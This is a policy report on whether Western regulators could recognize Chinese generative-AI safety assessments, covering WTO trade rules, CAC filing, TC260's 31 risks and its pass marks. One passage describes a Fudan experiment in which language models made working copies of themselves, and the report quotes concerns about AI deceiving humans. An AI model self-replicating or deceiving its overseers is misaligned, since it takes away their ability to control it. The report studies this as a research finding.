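# Different regulatory aims and the recognition of Chinese AI safety assessments

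## What recognizing a foreign safety assessment involves

A safety assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of a model or service against stated risks, ending in a report, a score or a decision. Recognition means that one authority accepts another's assessment in place of some or all of its own. Regulators routinely do this for electrical equipment and many other goods, but for AI it is still mostly a proposal. A specific difficulty between China and Western countries is that Chinese assessments of generative AI cover political content and social stability as well as hazards that any government would want to know about.

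Suppose a Chinese developer has submitted its generative AI service to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, and received a registration number. This procedure is called filing (bei'an, 备案). The developer now wants to offer the service in a Western country whose law requires a safety assessment. It gives the local regulator its registration number and asks for the filing to count toward that assessment, arguing that the Chinese authorities have already examined the model.

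To agree, the regulator would have to believe quite a lot:

- The service on offer is the one the developer filed, with the same model and the same safeguards, and it behaves about as safely in English or German as it did in Chinese.
- The Chinese tests covered the hazards that the regulator's own law addresses, and the pass mark was high enough.
- Whoever ran the tests was competent and reported the results honestly.
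- Someone in China will look again when the developer updates the model, and will tell foreign authorities if a problem turns up.

A registration number is evidence for almost none of this.

### Four things a regulator could accept

The developer does not have to ask for all of that at once. A regulator can accept a foreign test method, test result, certificate or entire regulatory regime, and the amount it has to take on trust grows in roughly that order.

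A regulator that accepts only a test method runs the Chinese-designed test itself or picks a laboratory to run it. It has to believe that the test measures the right thing, which it can check by reading the questions and the grading rules, but the test's origin hardly matters. Accepting a method is useful because AI evaluation has few agreed methods. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, says that a lack of standardization makes benchmark scores and red-teaming reports (records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) hard to verify or reproduce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with one co-lead from Beijing and one from Cambridge, similarly says that one model can receive different verdicts under different risk categories, benchmarks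 and red-team tasks.

Accepting a test result also means trusting the tester, because small choices in the set-up can change the result a great deal. These include how many attempts the tester made, what tools the model had, and how hard anyone tried to get past its refusals. The World Internet Conference wants evaluations to separate a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This distinction is very important to foreign readers. If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, it has good safeguards, but readers learn very little from that figure about what the model could do for someone who removed them. A regulator that accepts a result still decides for itself what the result means.

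A foreign authority that accepts a certificate, a body's statement that a product or an organization meets a requirement, also accepts someone else's judgment of how much is enough and relies on that body to check again later. Huawei's certificate shows how this can work without any trust in Chinese regulators. *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, a July 2026 article from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, reports that Huawei received certification in March under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covering five business groups and nearly 100 sites. SGS, a Swiss-based firm, did the audit and issued the certificate. A foreign authority that relied on it would be trusting an international standard and a Swiss auditor. The authority would learn about how Huawei manages AI, but not whether a given Huawei model is dangerous.

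Accepting a whole regime is the largest step. The regulator treats compliance with Chinese law as compliance with its own law and stops checking individual products. This rests on a finding that trade lawyers call equivalence, which means that the foreign rules, though different, achieve the importing country's regulatory objectives well enough. The importing country then depends on foreign officials to keep the rules adequate and to enforce them, even against companies they would prefer to protect.

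Accepting a registration number on its own means trusting the regime that issued it, yet the number provides less information than an ordinary test report. The developer in the example would probably do better to offer the test results behind the number instead.

### The test in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a treaty for requests of this kind, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. It governs technical regulations (mandatory rules for products) and conformity assessment (the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement). It is unclear how far the agreement applies to AI. Article 1.3 extends it to all products, but a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers looks more like a service, which would put it under a different WTO treaty. The agreement more clearly covers a car or a robot with a model inside. Even where it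 is not binding, its approach to recognition is clear enough to use as a guide.

Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires. It lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety, animal and plant life, and the environment. The list is preceded by "inter alia", so other objectives may qualify. China could argue that social stability is another legitimate objective or part of national security, and a European government could say the same of fundamental rights.

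Under Article 2.7, members "shall give positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, even where these differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules "adequately fulfil the objectives of their own regulations". To meet this condition, a Chinese rule must adequately fulfil every objective of the importing country's rule. Any other objectives it fulfils are irrelevant to the comparison.

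Extra Chinese aims therefore don't rule out recognition by themselves. A Chinese rule that kept models from helping with weapons, protected children and also suppressed criticism of the Communist Party could be equivalent to a Western rule with only the first two aims. A regulator who rejected it only because it also covered political content would be applying a different test from the one in Article 2.7. The regulator may have good reasons to do so, but would need to state them. The duty is weak, though, because members only have to consider equivalence, and the importing country judges whether it is satisfied.

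Article 6.1 covers assessments rather than rules. Members must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", even when the procedures differ from their own, if they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. The assurance has to concern the "applicable" regulations or standards, which most naturally means those of the importing country. This helps a Chinese laboratory that tests a product against European rules, but it does much less for a developer whose laboratory tested against Chinese rules. Someone would first have to show that the Chinese rules serve the European objectives, which is again the question under Article 2.7.

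The same article provides for consultations on whether the foreign assessment bodies have "adequate and enduring technical competence", of which accreditation is one sign, and on limiting acceptance to designated bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, which follows this pattern, a body outside the Union can do the work of an EU assessment body only if its country has an agreement with the Union. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

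Article 5.2.7 fits AI badly. When a product changes after its assessment, the article limits the new assessment to what is necessary to decide whether there is still adequate confidence that the product meets the requirements. This is easy to decide for a kettle with a new handle, but retraining a language model can change its behavior in ways the developer didn't intend, so most of the original assessment may need to be repeated. The World Internet Conference recommends continued evaluation as versions and uses change, and a new review after every major update.

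### How different aims can still block recognition

The one-way test removes a weak objection to Chinese assessments and leaves at least four serious ones.

The assessment may leave out a hazard that the importing country cares about. *AI Safety in China #21*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reported that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks, the severe hazards that come with more capable models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how China could extend its generative AI requirements to mandate dangerous-capability evaluations, which suggests that the requirements do not already do so. These evaluations test whether a model can do or help with something severely harmful, even if it would normally refuse. Such an omission means the rule as a whole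 is not equivalent, but the rest of the assessment can still be useful, and the importing regulator could test the missing hazard itself.

An overall score can also hide a hazard that the assessment covers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, translated a generative AI standard from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and counted more than 30 safety risks in it. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with a pass mark of 95 percent, 20 questions concern weapons. A model that gives dangerous answers to all 20 and good answers to everything else scores 98 percent and passes, and a foreign regulator who sees only the overall result would not learn about the dangerous answers. The assessor could easily fix this by reporting the weapons score separately, but someone has to be willing to release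 it.

Chinese and Western rules could also require opposite behavior. The TC260 document contains guidelines on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. If a Western rule required accurate or politically neutral answers to the same questions, one answer could not satisfy both. But many Chinese requirements don't conflict with Western ones. In its note on a later draft national standard, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a main focus on content the Party finds objectionable. Its examples include pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Western governments also restrict several of these in some form. And where Western law has no rule on how a chatbot discusses Chinese history, a model can refuse to discuss it, as a Chinese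 rule may require, without breaking a Western one. Where the rules do conflict, the developer can release a different version abroad, but the Chinese assessment would not have covered that version.

Access can be a problem even when an assessment covers every hazard and measures each one well. A thorough tester may need the model's weights, details of its safeguards or its training data, and will end up with a list of attacks that worked. A Western regulator may not want a foreign state to hold such a list for a service that its own citizens and companies use. Recognition could reduce this exposure for Western developers, since a model tested at home would not have to go to a Chinese laboratory. But each side would probably want to watch the other's laboratories at work before relying on them, and joint testing means sharing models or methods of attack. The WTO agreement protects commercial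 confidentiality during assessment, and its preamble leaves countries free to take measures necessary for their essential security interests, so a government that refused on these grounds could cite the agreement's text in support. The World Internet Conference mentions privacy-preserving audits and hardware attestation (cryptographic proof of what a chip is running) as possible aids to explore.

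### Anquan: safety or security

A regulator will probably read a Chinese assessment in translation, and the translator has to render anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", as one or the other. English speakers in AI policy tend to use "safety" for harm that a system causes through its own behavior or through misuse, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state, so either choice can mislead the regulator about what the assessment covers.

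The Chinese title of the draft national standard just mentioned contains the word twice. CSET translated it as "Cybersecurity" the first time and "Safety" the second. In its note on the finalized text, CSET wrote of improving "the safety and security" of AI services, which avoids choosing between the two. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford project, used only "security" in the title of a Chinese think tank's white paper, calling it an "AI Security White Paper". The white paper traces "security issues" from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English readers would call those safety worries, and some would have skipped the document because the title led them to expect a paper about hacking.

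Names of institutions also change in translation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) is more literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. The word translated as "safety" (安全) could just as correctly be translated as "security".

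The choice between "safety" and "security" in translation matters because the English words now have different political connotations. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that in Washington "safety" suggests a vulnerability that countries share, while "security" suggests an advantage to maximize. The same Chinese document therefore reads as an opening for cooperation when translated with "safety" and as a statement of state interest when translated with "security".

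Observers disagree about how far the meaning of *anquan* has moved. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, as saying that the ambiguous term in policy documents has started to include international concerns, including existential risk. It also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The China Media Project urges caution, and treats a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and others signed in December 2024 as an example of imagined convergence. Sheehan's claim and this warning seem compatible, because a word can take on new concerns without losing the old political ones. A regulator should therefore ignore an assessment's title and read its list of hazards and test questions.

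### Whether any Western authority recognizes a Chinese assessment

As of November 2026, no example has surfaced of a Western authority accepting a Chinese AI safety assessment in place of its own. An unpublicized arrangement, or one confined to a narrow sector, would be easy to miss. But people with good reason to publicize such recognition describe it as something still to be achieved. The World Internet Conference report, dated November 2026, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It advises governments and companies to begin with exchanges on method and joint evaluations, and then to "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The APP article, which is favorable about China's record, lists getting certificates recognized abroad and test reports trusted by foreign regulators among the remaining hurdles.

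According to the World Internet Conference report, fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed have "relatively stable arrangements" under a heading that begins with mutual recognition of certification. This figure does not measure how many countries recognize each other's AI assessments. Under the scoring rules, a country can qualify without any recognition arrangement, through cross-border investigations, rulings on foreign AI providers and a complaints mechanism. The only item on recognition is whether the national accreditation body has signed a general international arrangement, and those arrangements are not specific to AI.

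Chinese certification in general does find foreign partners. SESEC, a European standards-liaison project in China, reports the Chinese market regulator's claim of 15 mutual recognition agreements in *China Reports Major Progress in Quality Certification International Cooperation* (2026). The regulator has also recommended 84 Chinese bodies to international schemes for electrical and renewable-energy products.

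A regulator willing to accept a foreign AI safety assessment might also lack the means to do so. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the technical capacity to evaluate models and the authority to act on the results. In both systems, the people who know most about testing often have no regulatory power, so the official best placed to judge the Chinese developer's test report may have no authority to accept it.

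## How China assesses and registers generative AI services

Suppose the developer from the earlier example is a Hangzhou company that has trained its own language model and wants to launch a chatbot for the public in mainland China. It must first file the service with the CAC, which requires testing the model against a list of 31 risks and reporting the results. The list does not include weapons or cyberattacks by name. The company can do the testing itself, and the model passes the main test if 90 percent of its sampled answers are acceptable. If the filing succeeds, the CAC gives the chatbot a number and adds it to a public list.

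### Which services have to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) in July 2023. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that a company offering its model only through a programming interface (API) also counts as a provider.

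According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or get people to act together. Their providers must ask the CAC for a security assessment and follow the older rules on filing algorithms. The final text is narrower on paper than the April 2023 draft, which would have required an assessment of every generative AI service for the public.

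It may not be much narrower in practice. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies, lists translation tools, coding assistants and customer-support functions among the products that may have to file. Few people would consider a coding assistant a means of mobilizing society.

Article 2 also exempts from the measures companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary by Han Kun lawyers, says this greatly reduces the compliance burden during research and development and reassures companies that use AI internally. A more recent practitioner article, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, says a closed tool for employees is in principle outside the rules, although laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply.

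The Hangzhou company could therefore train a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, let hundreds of its engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and never file it. This is sensible for ordinary office software, but some of the worst outcomes with a frontier model don't require a public launch. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an AI agent could do damage while the company was still testing it. Chinese authorities would get no test results for such a model through the filing system, so they would have none to share with anyone.

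The measures also do not cover a service that the company offers only abroad. This complicates recognition, because a foreign regulator may be most interested in that version.

### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

China has three procedures with similar names, and the Hangzhou company will probably go through two of them.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
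|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Recommendation rules (2022), deep synthesis rules (2023) | Interim Measures (2023) | CAC notices under the Interim Measures |
| Object | An algorithm used in an online service | A generative AI service with its own model | An application that directly calls a filed model |
| Office | CAC, through an online system | Local cyberspace office, then the national CAC | Local cyberspace office |
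| Total on 31 October 2026 | Not part of this count | 1,245 | 955 |

The algorithm registry is the oldest of these procedures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules, says the recommendation rules of March 2022 cover algorithms that generate, personalize, rank or filter content, or that make scheduling decisions. Providers have to file if their algorithms have the public-opinion or mobilization potential described in Article 17. Many of the other duties concern consumers. For example, a platform may not use people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and it must let them turn personalization off.

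The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 cover synthetic text, voices, music, images and virtual people, and focus on whether this content is authentic. They extended algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. The two sets of rules overlap for chatbots, but Han Kun found that the CAC's online form combines them into one category, so a company selects only one option.

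The generative AI filing is the procedure that involves testing the model's answers. A company needs it if it trained its own model, or if it uses its own servers to offer the public an open model that nobody has filed.

Registration is for companies that build services on another company's model. Suppose a language school builds a tutoring app on the Hangzhou company's model. The school has to register the app with its local office, even though the model has already been filed. Mondaq describes a local inspection in which officials rejected a company's argument that the model's filing covered its service, and made the company correct the problem. When it registers, the school has to explain who runs the app, which model it calls, what it does and how the school will meet its own safety duties. It doesn't have to account for the training data again.

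The boundary between filing and registration is unclear when someone changes the model. Writing prompts or connecting the model to a collection of documents doesn't usually change its status. Substantial retraining can mean that the app's operator now controls a separate model and needs a full filing, but the authorities have not published a threshold. An app with only a registration number may therefore run on a model that differs somewhat from the one its supplier tested.

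### Article 4 and the 31 risks

Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text) sets the substantive limits. Its first item requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. It also forbids the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, as well as false and harmful information. The second item requires measures against discrimination. The remaining items cover unfair competition, people's health, reputation and privacy, and the accuracy and transparency of the service.

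TC260 turned these principles into something a company can test. It published the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024, and SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes it as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. Its successor is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The English translation appeared as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Both documents list the same 31 risks and use them to judge training data and model answers:

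| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Rights of others | 7 | Physical and mental health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
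| Special requirements of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850, or about three quarters, are in the first two groups. Much of the table would look familiar to a Western regulator, including the whole group on discrimination. The core socialist values group is harder to use because it combines terrorism with harm to the country's image. Even if the company released a separate score for this group, a foreign reader couldn't tell whether the failures involved terrorism or the country's image.

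### Rules on training data

Before the company collects data from a website or another source, it must check a sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", it must not collect from that source. It checks the data again after collection, with the same limit. Illegal and unhealthy information mainly means the first four groups in the table, so a privacy violation counts the same as incitement to separatism.

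The company then has to filter all the data before training. A manual check of at least 4,000 items must find at least 96 percent of them clean, and an automated check of at least a tenth of the data must find 98 percent clean. The national standard applies these checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

Other rules concern where the data came from and whether the company may use it:

- Each language must have several sources. If the company uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither document gives a ratio.
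- The company may not collect from websites that forbid crawling, and it needs contracts for data it buys.
- Personal information in the data generally requires the consent of the people concerned, with separate consent for sensitive information.
- Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type. If this is a menu option, they should reach it in no more than four clicks.

A European data-protection official would recognize most of these requirements. One exception is a clause in TC260-003 that forbade training on information blocked under Chinese cybersecurity rules. The national standard does not repeat that clause.

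The data rules can make it harder for a company to release a different version abroad. The company can quickly remove a keyword filter from its foreign service, but if it filtered political material out of the training data, the foreign version will have the same gaps unless the company trains the model further or retrains it from scratch.

### The tests and their pass marks

For the tests themselves, the company needs a keyword library and several banks of questions.

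The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other risks have no minimum. The company should update the library at least once a week. It can use the keywords to filter training data, check what users type and grade the model's answers.

The main question bank should have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the company should update it monthly. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and grades the answers by hand. Software grades the answers to a second sample of at least 1,000 questions. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of answers have to pass under each method. TC260-003 specified separate automated checks with keywords and with a classification model, a program that sorts answers into safe and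 unsafe.

Both documents define the answers as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The score should therefore reflect the model without the filters the finished chatbot adds. This is more useful to a foreign regulator than a test of the finished product, since the filters might differ abroad. However, a refusal counts as a pass, so the score still reflects the model's safeguards, not its underlying capabilities.

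The company also tests refusals, using two further banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it shouldn't answer. It may refuse at most 5 percent of a similar sample of questions that it should answer, including questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A general-purpose chatbot therefore can't pass by declining to talk about China. A specialized one can refuse topics outside its field, in which case the company tests whether it does.

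The company writes all of these questions itself, so one company's 96 percent may be easier to achieve than another's 92 percent, and nobody can tell without seeing the questions. Unlike TC260-003, the national standard requires the question banks to cover every language the service supports. That should help a regulator in an English-speaking country, but a bank with 1,950 Chinese questions and 50 English ones could arguably meet the requirement.

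### A model can fail every question on one hazard and pass

In the earlier example, a model failed all 20 weapons questions and still scored 98 percent. Suppose those questions concern nerve agents. The example assumed a pass mark of 95 percent, but the real one is 90 percent, so the model could fail another 80 questions and still pass.

Neither document has a rule that would clearly catch this. The minimum numbers of questions per risk apply only to the question bank. They do not set a pass mark for each risk or guarantee how many of those questions end up in the random sample. TC260-003 required a separate result for each provision in its main chapters, but the 31 risks are in an appendix, so the answers to all of them count toward one overall score.

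The problem extends beyond weapons. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern subversion, the minimum for that risk. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these, and a model that failed every one could still score 97.5 percent. The CAC seems very unlikely to accept such a chatbot, which suggests that officials look at more than the score. It is unknown whether they would look as closely at answers about nerve agents.

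The refusal test might detect the problem, depending on how the company built its question bank. If 20 of 300 sampled questions concerned nerve agents and the model answered them all, its refusal rate would be at most 93.3 percent and it would fail. With 12 such questions, it could reach 96 percent and pass. If a bank of 500 questions had the minimum of 20 on a given risk, a sample of 300 would include 12 of them on average. But the minimum applies only to the core-values and discrimination risks, and a company could meet it without including any question on nerve agents.

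An assessor who noticed the 20 bad answers could still insist on a correction. The national standard requires models to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and companies to deal promptly with safety issues they find through monitoring. These duties are reasonable, but they rely on someone noticing the problem. An outsider could verify compliance much more easily if the rule required, say, a 99 percent pass rate for each severe hazard.

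### Weapons and cyberattack in the two documents

An assessor who wanted to test whether a model would explain how to make a nerve agent would have to decide which of the 31 risks this falls under. It could be "endangering national security", "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" or "other content prohibited by laws", and so could help with a cyberattack. "Promotion of terrorism" does not quite fit a factual recipe. A conscientious company would probably test for both, but a company that tested for neither could still claim to have covered all 31 risks.

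TC260-003 did mention these hazards in chapter 4, its general provisions. In CSET's translation, that chapter told providers to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to pay attention to longer-term risks such as self-replication. But the document required companies to assess compliance only with chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete the whole assessment without asking the model any questions about weapons.

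The national standard does not contain the passage. Its cybersecurity rules protect the model and its users from attackers. For instance, companies must monitor for malicious inputs and inspect models for hidden backdoors, but they don't have to test whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

The Chinese government does pay attention to this hazard. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation, in which the ministry names technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and warns of attacks on critical infrastructure. But export control is a separate system under different ministries, and a filing number doesn't show whether a model has gone through it.

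Some other changes in the national standard loosen the requirements or make them less formal. It drops TC260-003's requirements that companies assess the supply chain for their chips and software, and that they use only filed models when they build on someone else's. The list of 31 risks, which was in a normative appendix and therefore part of the requirements, is now "for reference". The refusal thresholds are also "for reference", although the 90 percent pass mark is in the main text. The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, and CSET says in its note to the translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

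The national standard is also much more detailed. For almost every requirement, it specifies which records an assessor should open, how many to sample and what result to expect. It adds rules for models that run on phones, and its stated purpose is to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A foreign laboratory trying to repeat the Chinese assessment would find this newer document easier to follow, even if it is formally less binding.

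### From the report to the public list

The company then writes a report on its results. TC260-003 let the company do the testing itself or hire a third party. If it did the testing itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the overall assessment, and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. However, one person could sign in two capacities. The national standard has no equivalent rule on signatures.

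The report also did not have to show that the company met every requirement. If the company failed some, the report had to conclude that it had "partially" met the requirements and explain how it planned to meet the rest. TC260-003 did not say whether the CAC would accept a filing on that basis. A foreign regulator therefore can't assume that a company with a filing number met every requirement, although the CAC may well insist on this in practice.

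The company applies through its local cyberspace office, in this case in Zhejiang province, and the filing is complete once the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts it. The CAC's notice of filings for September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), confirms these roles but doesn't explain how officials review a report or whether they ask the model their own questions.

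Beijing officials offer companies one-on-one guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, and 216 models had completed filing there by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Apple's entry shows what the public can see once the process is complete. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that the CAC listed "Apple Intelligence" under Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, with a filing date of 8 July 2026 and iPhones as its intended use. The entry has no test score. Its number, Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, contains a place, a product name and what looks like a date (16 June 2025) and a serial number. That date is more than a year before the filing, so it may be when Apple applied. If so, Apple waited much longer than the Beijing average.

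By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered 955 applications. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 filed services for December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 for the end of 2025. The total grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These figures count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

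### After the launch

The Hangzhou company can now launch its chatbot, and it must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's information page. Under rules in force since September 2025, it must also label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

A provider may have to report incidents to the Chinese authorities. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* summarizes a TC260 guide from September 2025 that sorts incidents into four levels. The more serious ones include grave violations of core socialist values and large data leaks. Under the guide, a provider should alert the authorities immediately if five of these more serious incidents occur within 24 hours, if more than 10,000 users are affected, or if there could be harmful social effects. A foreign regulator that had relied on the filing would need a separate agreement to receive these reports.

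The CAC also looks for companies that skipped the procedure, and it made missing filings and registrations a priority in its 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications. In the first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Mondaq. That number includes other violations, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. Still, the campaign suggests that filing works more like a license than the English word implies.

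The system is weaker on updates. The national standard requires companies to organize a new in-house assessment after important changes to a model, but companies decide which changes are "important". In September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to the filing information of only one service, although the list already had 1,112 services at the end of August. Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in those two months. It seems more likely that most updates never reach the public record than that officials review them without announcing them.

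In the iPhone example, Apple's listing includes its own number and one for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen that ends in 20230901. Alibaba has released several new generations of the model since September 2023, so this number also seems to identify a service whose underlying model can change.

### The 2026 rules on human-like services

If the Hangzhou company gives its chatbot a personality and markets it as a companion, it must also follow the interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, which the CAC and four other departments published on 10 April 2026. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers are responsible for security from deployment through upgrades to the end of the service, and that they may not give users' interaction data to third parties. The measures took effect in July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*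 (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin. The CAC's notice for September and October includes one filed service of this kind.

Officials had already acted in this area under existing rules. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app with AI characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content.

Since 2022 the CAC has made binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services, content labels and now artificial companions. Each set of rules is based on a type of service or content and what it might do to users or public debate, rather than on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. If this continues, Chinese requirements will increasingly overlap with Western rules on consumer protection and privacy, while tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities will remain outside the filing system. A general AI law could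 change this. China's economic planning agency spoke in July 2026 of speeding up work on one, but no such law is in force yet.

### What a filing number tells a foreign regulator

When the Hangzhou company presents its number abroad, a regulator can look it up on the CAC's list. A genuine entry shows that a particular company in China takes responsibility for the service and that the CAC has accepted its filing. The company probably also has a test report, a question bank and records of how it filtered its training data. This is useful because many developers elsewhere have never had to produce such records for a government.

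The number doesn't identify the model version, the tester or the score. It also doesn't show that the company asked about any hazard outside the 31 listed risks, or that the foreign service is the same as the Chinese one.

If the company also hands over its report and graded answers, it should be possible to break the results down by risk without repeating the tests, because the national standard requires a procedure for identifying each of the 31 risks. The regulator could then ignore the answers about the national image and read those about privacy or discrimination, but there may be no results for nerve agents or malware.

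## Frontier risks in Chinese frameworks, standards and tests

Chinese officials have written about AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control since at least February 2024, but mostly in guidance. The binding rules and the filing tests concentrate on content. The Chinese tests that most resemble Western ones for severe hazards come from a state-backed research laboratory and a Beijing social enterprise, and neither organization can stop a company from releasing a model. A Chinese model may therefore have been tested on nerve agents or malware, but a foreign regulator would have to look for the results in a research report rather than in the model's filing.

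### The passage that the national standard dropped

In its passage on malware and weapons, TC260-003 also told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, in CSET's translation. A document covering ordinary chatbots therefore mentioned severe risks by February 2024, although companies didn't have to test for them and the later national standard omitted the passage.

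The people who wrote the national standard probably knew about these risks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China list Fudan University among the drafting organizations, and Yang Min and Pan Xudong among the main drafters. In December 2024, two Fudan researchers with those names had published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper in which they gave language models access to a computer and asked them to make working copies of themselves. A Llama model from Meta succeeded in half of the trials, and a Qwen model from Alibaba in nine out of ten. The experiment suggests that at least two of the drafters took self-replication seriously, though it doesn't show that a model could escape from a company's secured servers, because the models had suitable tools and access to their own files.

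The format of the standard may explain the omission better. An instruction to pay attention to long-term risks doesn't fit a checklist of records and expected results. The drafters could have turned it into a test, as they did with discrimination and privacy, but that would have required agreement on what to ask and how much help from a model is too much. By then, TC260 also had another place to address severe risks.

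### The two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international cooperation, and to build consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, describes Version 1.0 as a declaration. The framework already covered the risk of malicious actors getting access to nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge, and the extreme scenario of a self-aware AI beyond human control.

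TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response center, released Version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 under the guidance of the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgments include leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The new version is more practical than the first, which gave separate advice to developers, providers and users. It arranges more than 30 measures by stage, covering research, deployment, operation and use. During research, for example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and before deployment they should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities.

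The framework divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks, such as unexplainable outputs, biased training data and vulnerability to attack, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as deepfakes and fraud, come from how people use it. Derivative risks, such as job losses and energy consumption, are the wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the third class as new in version 2.0, but Geopolitechs finds all three in the first version. Both describe version 2.0's list as more detailed.

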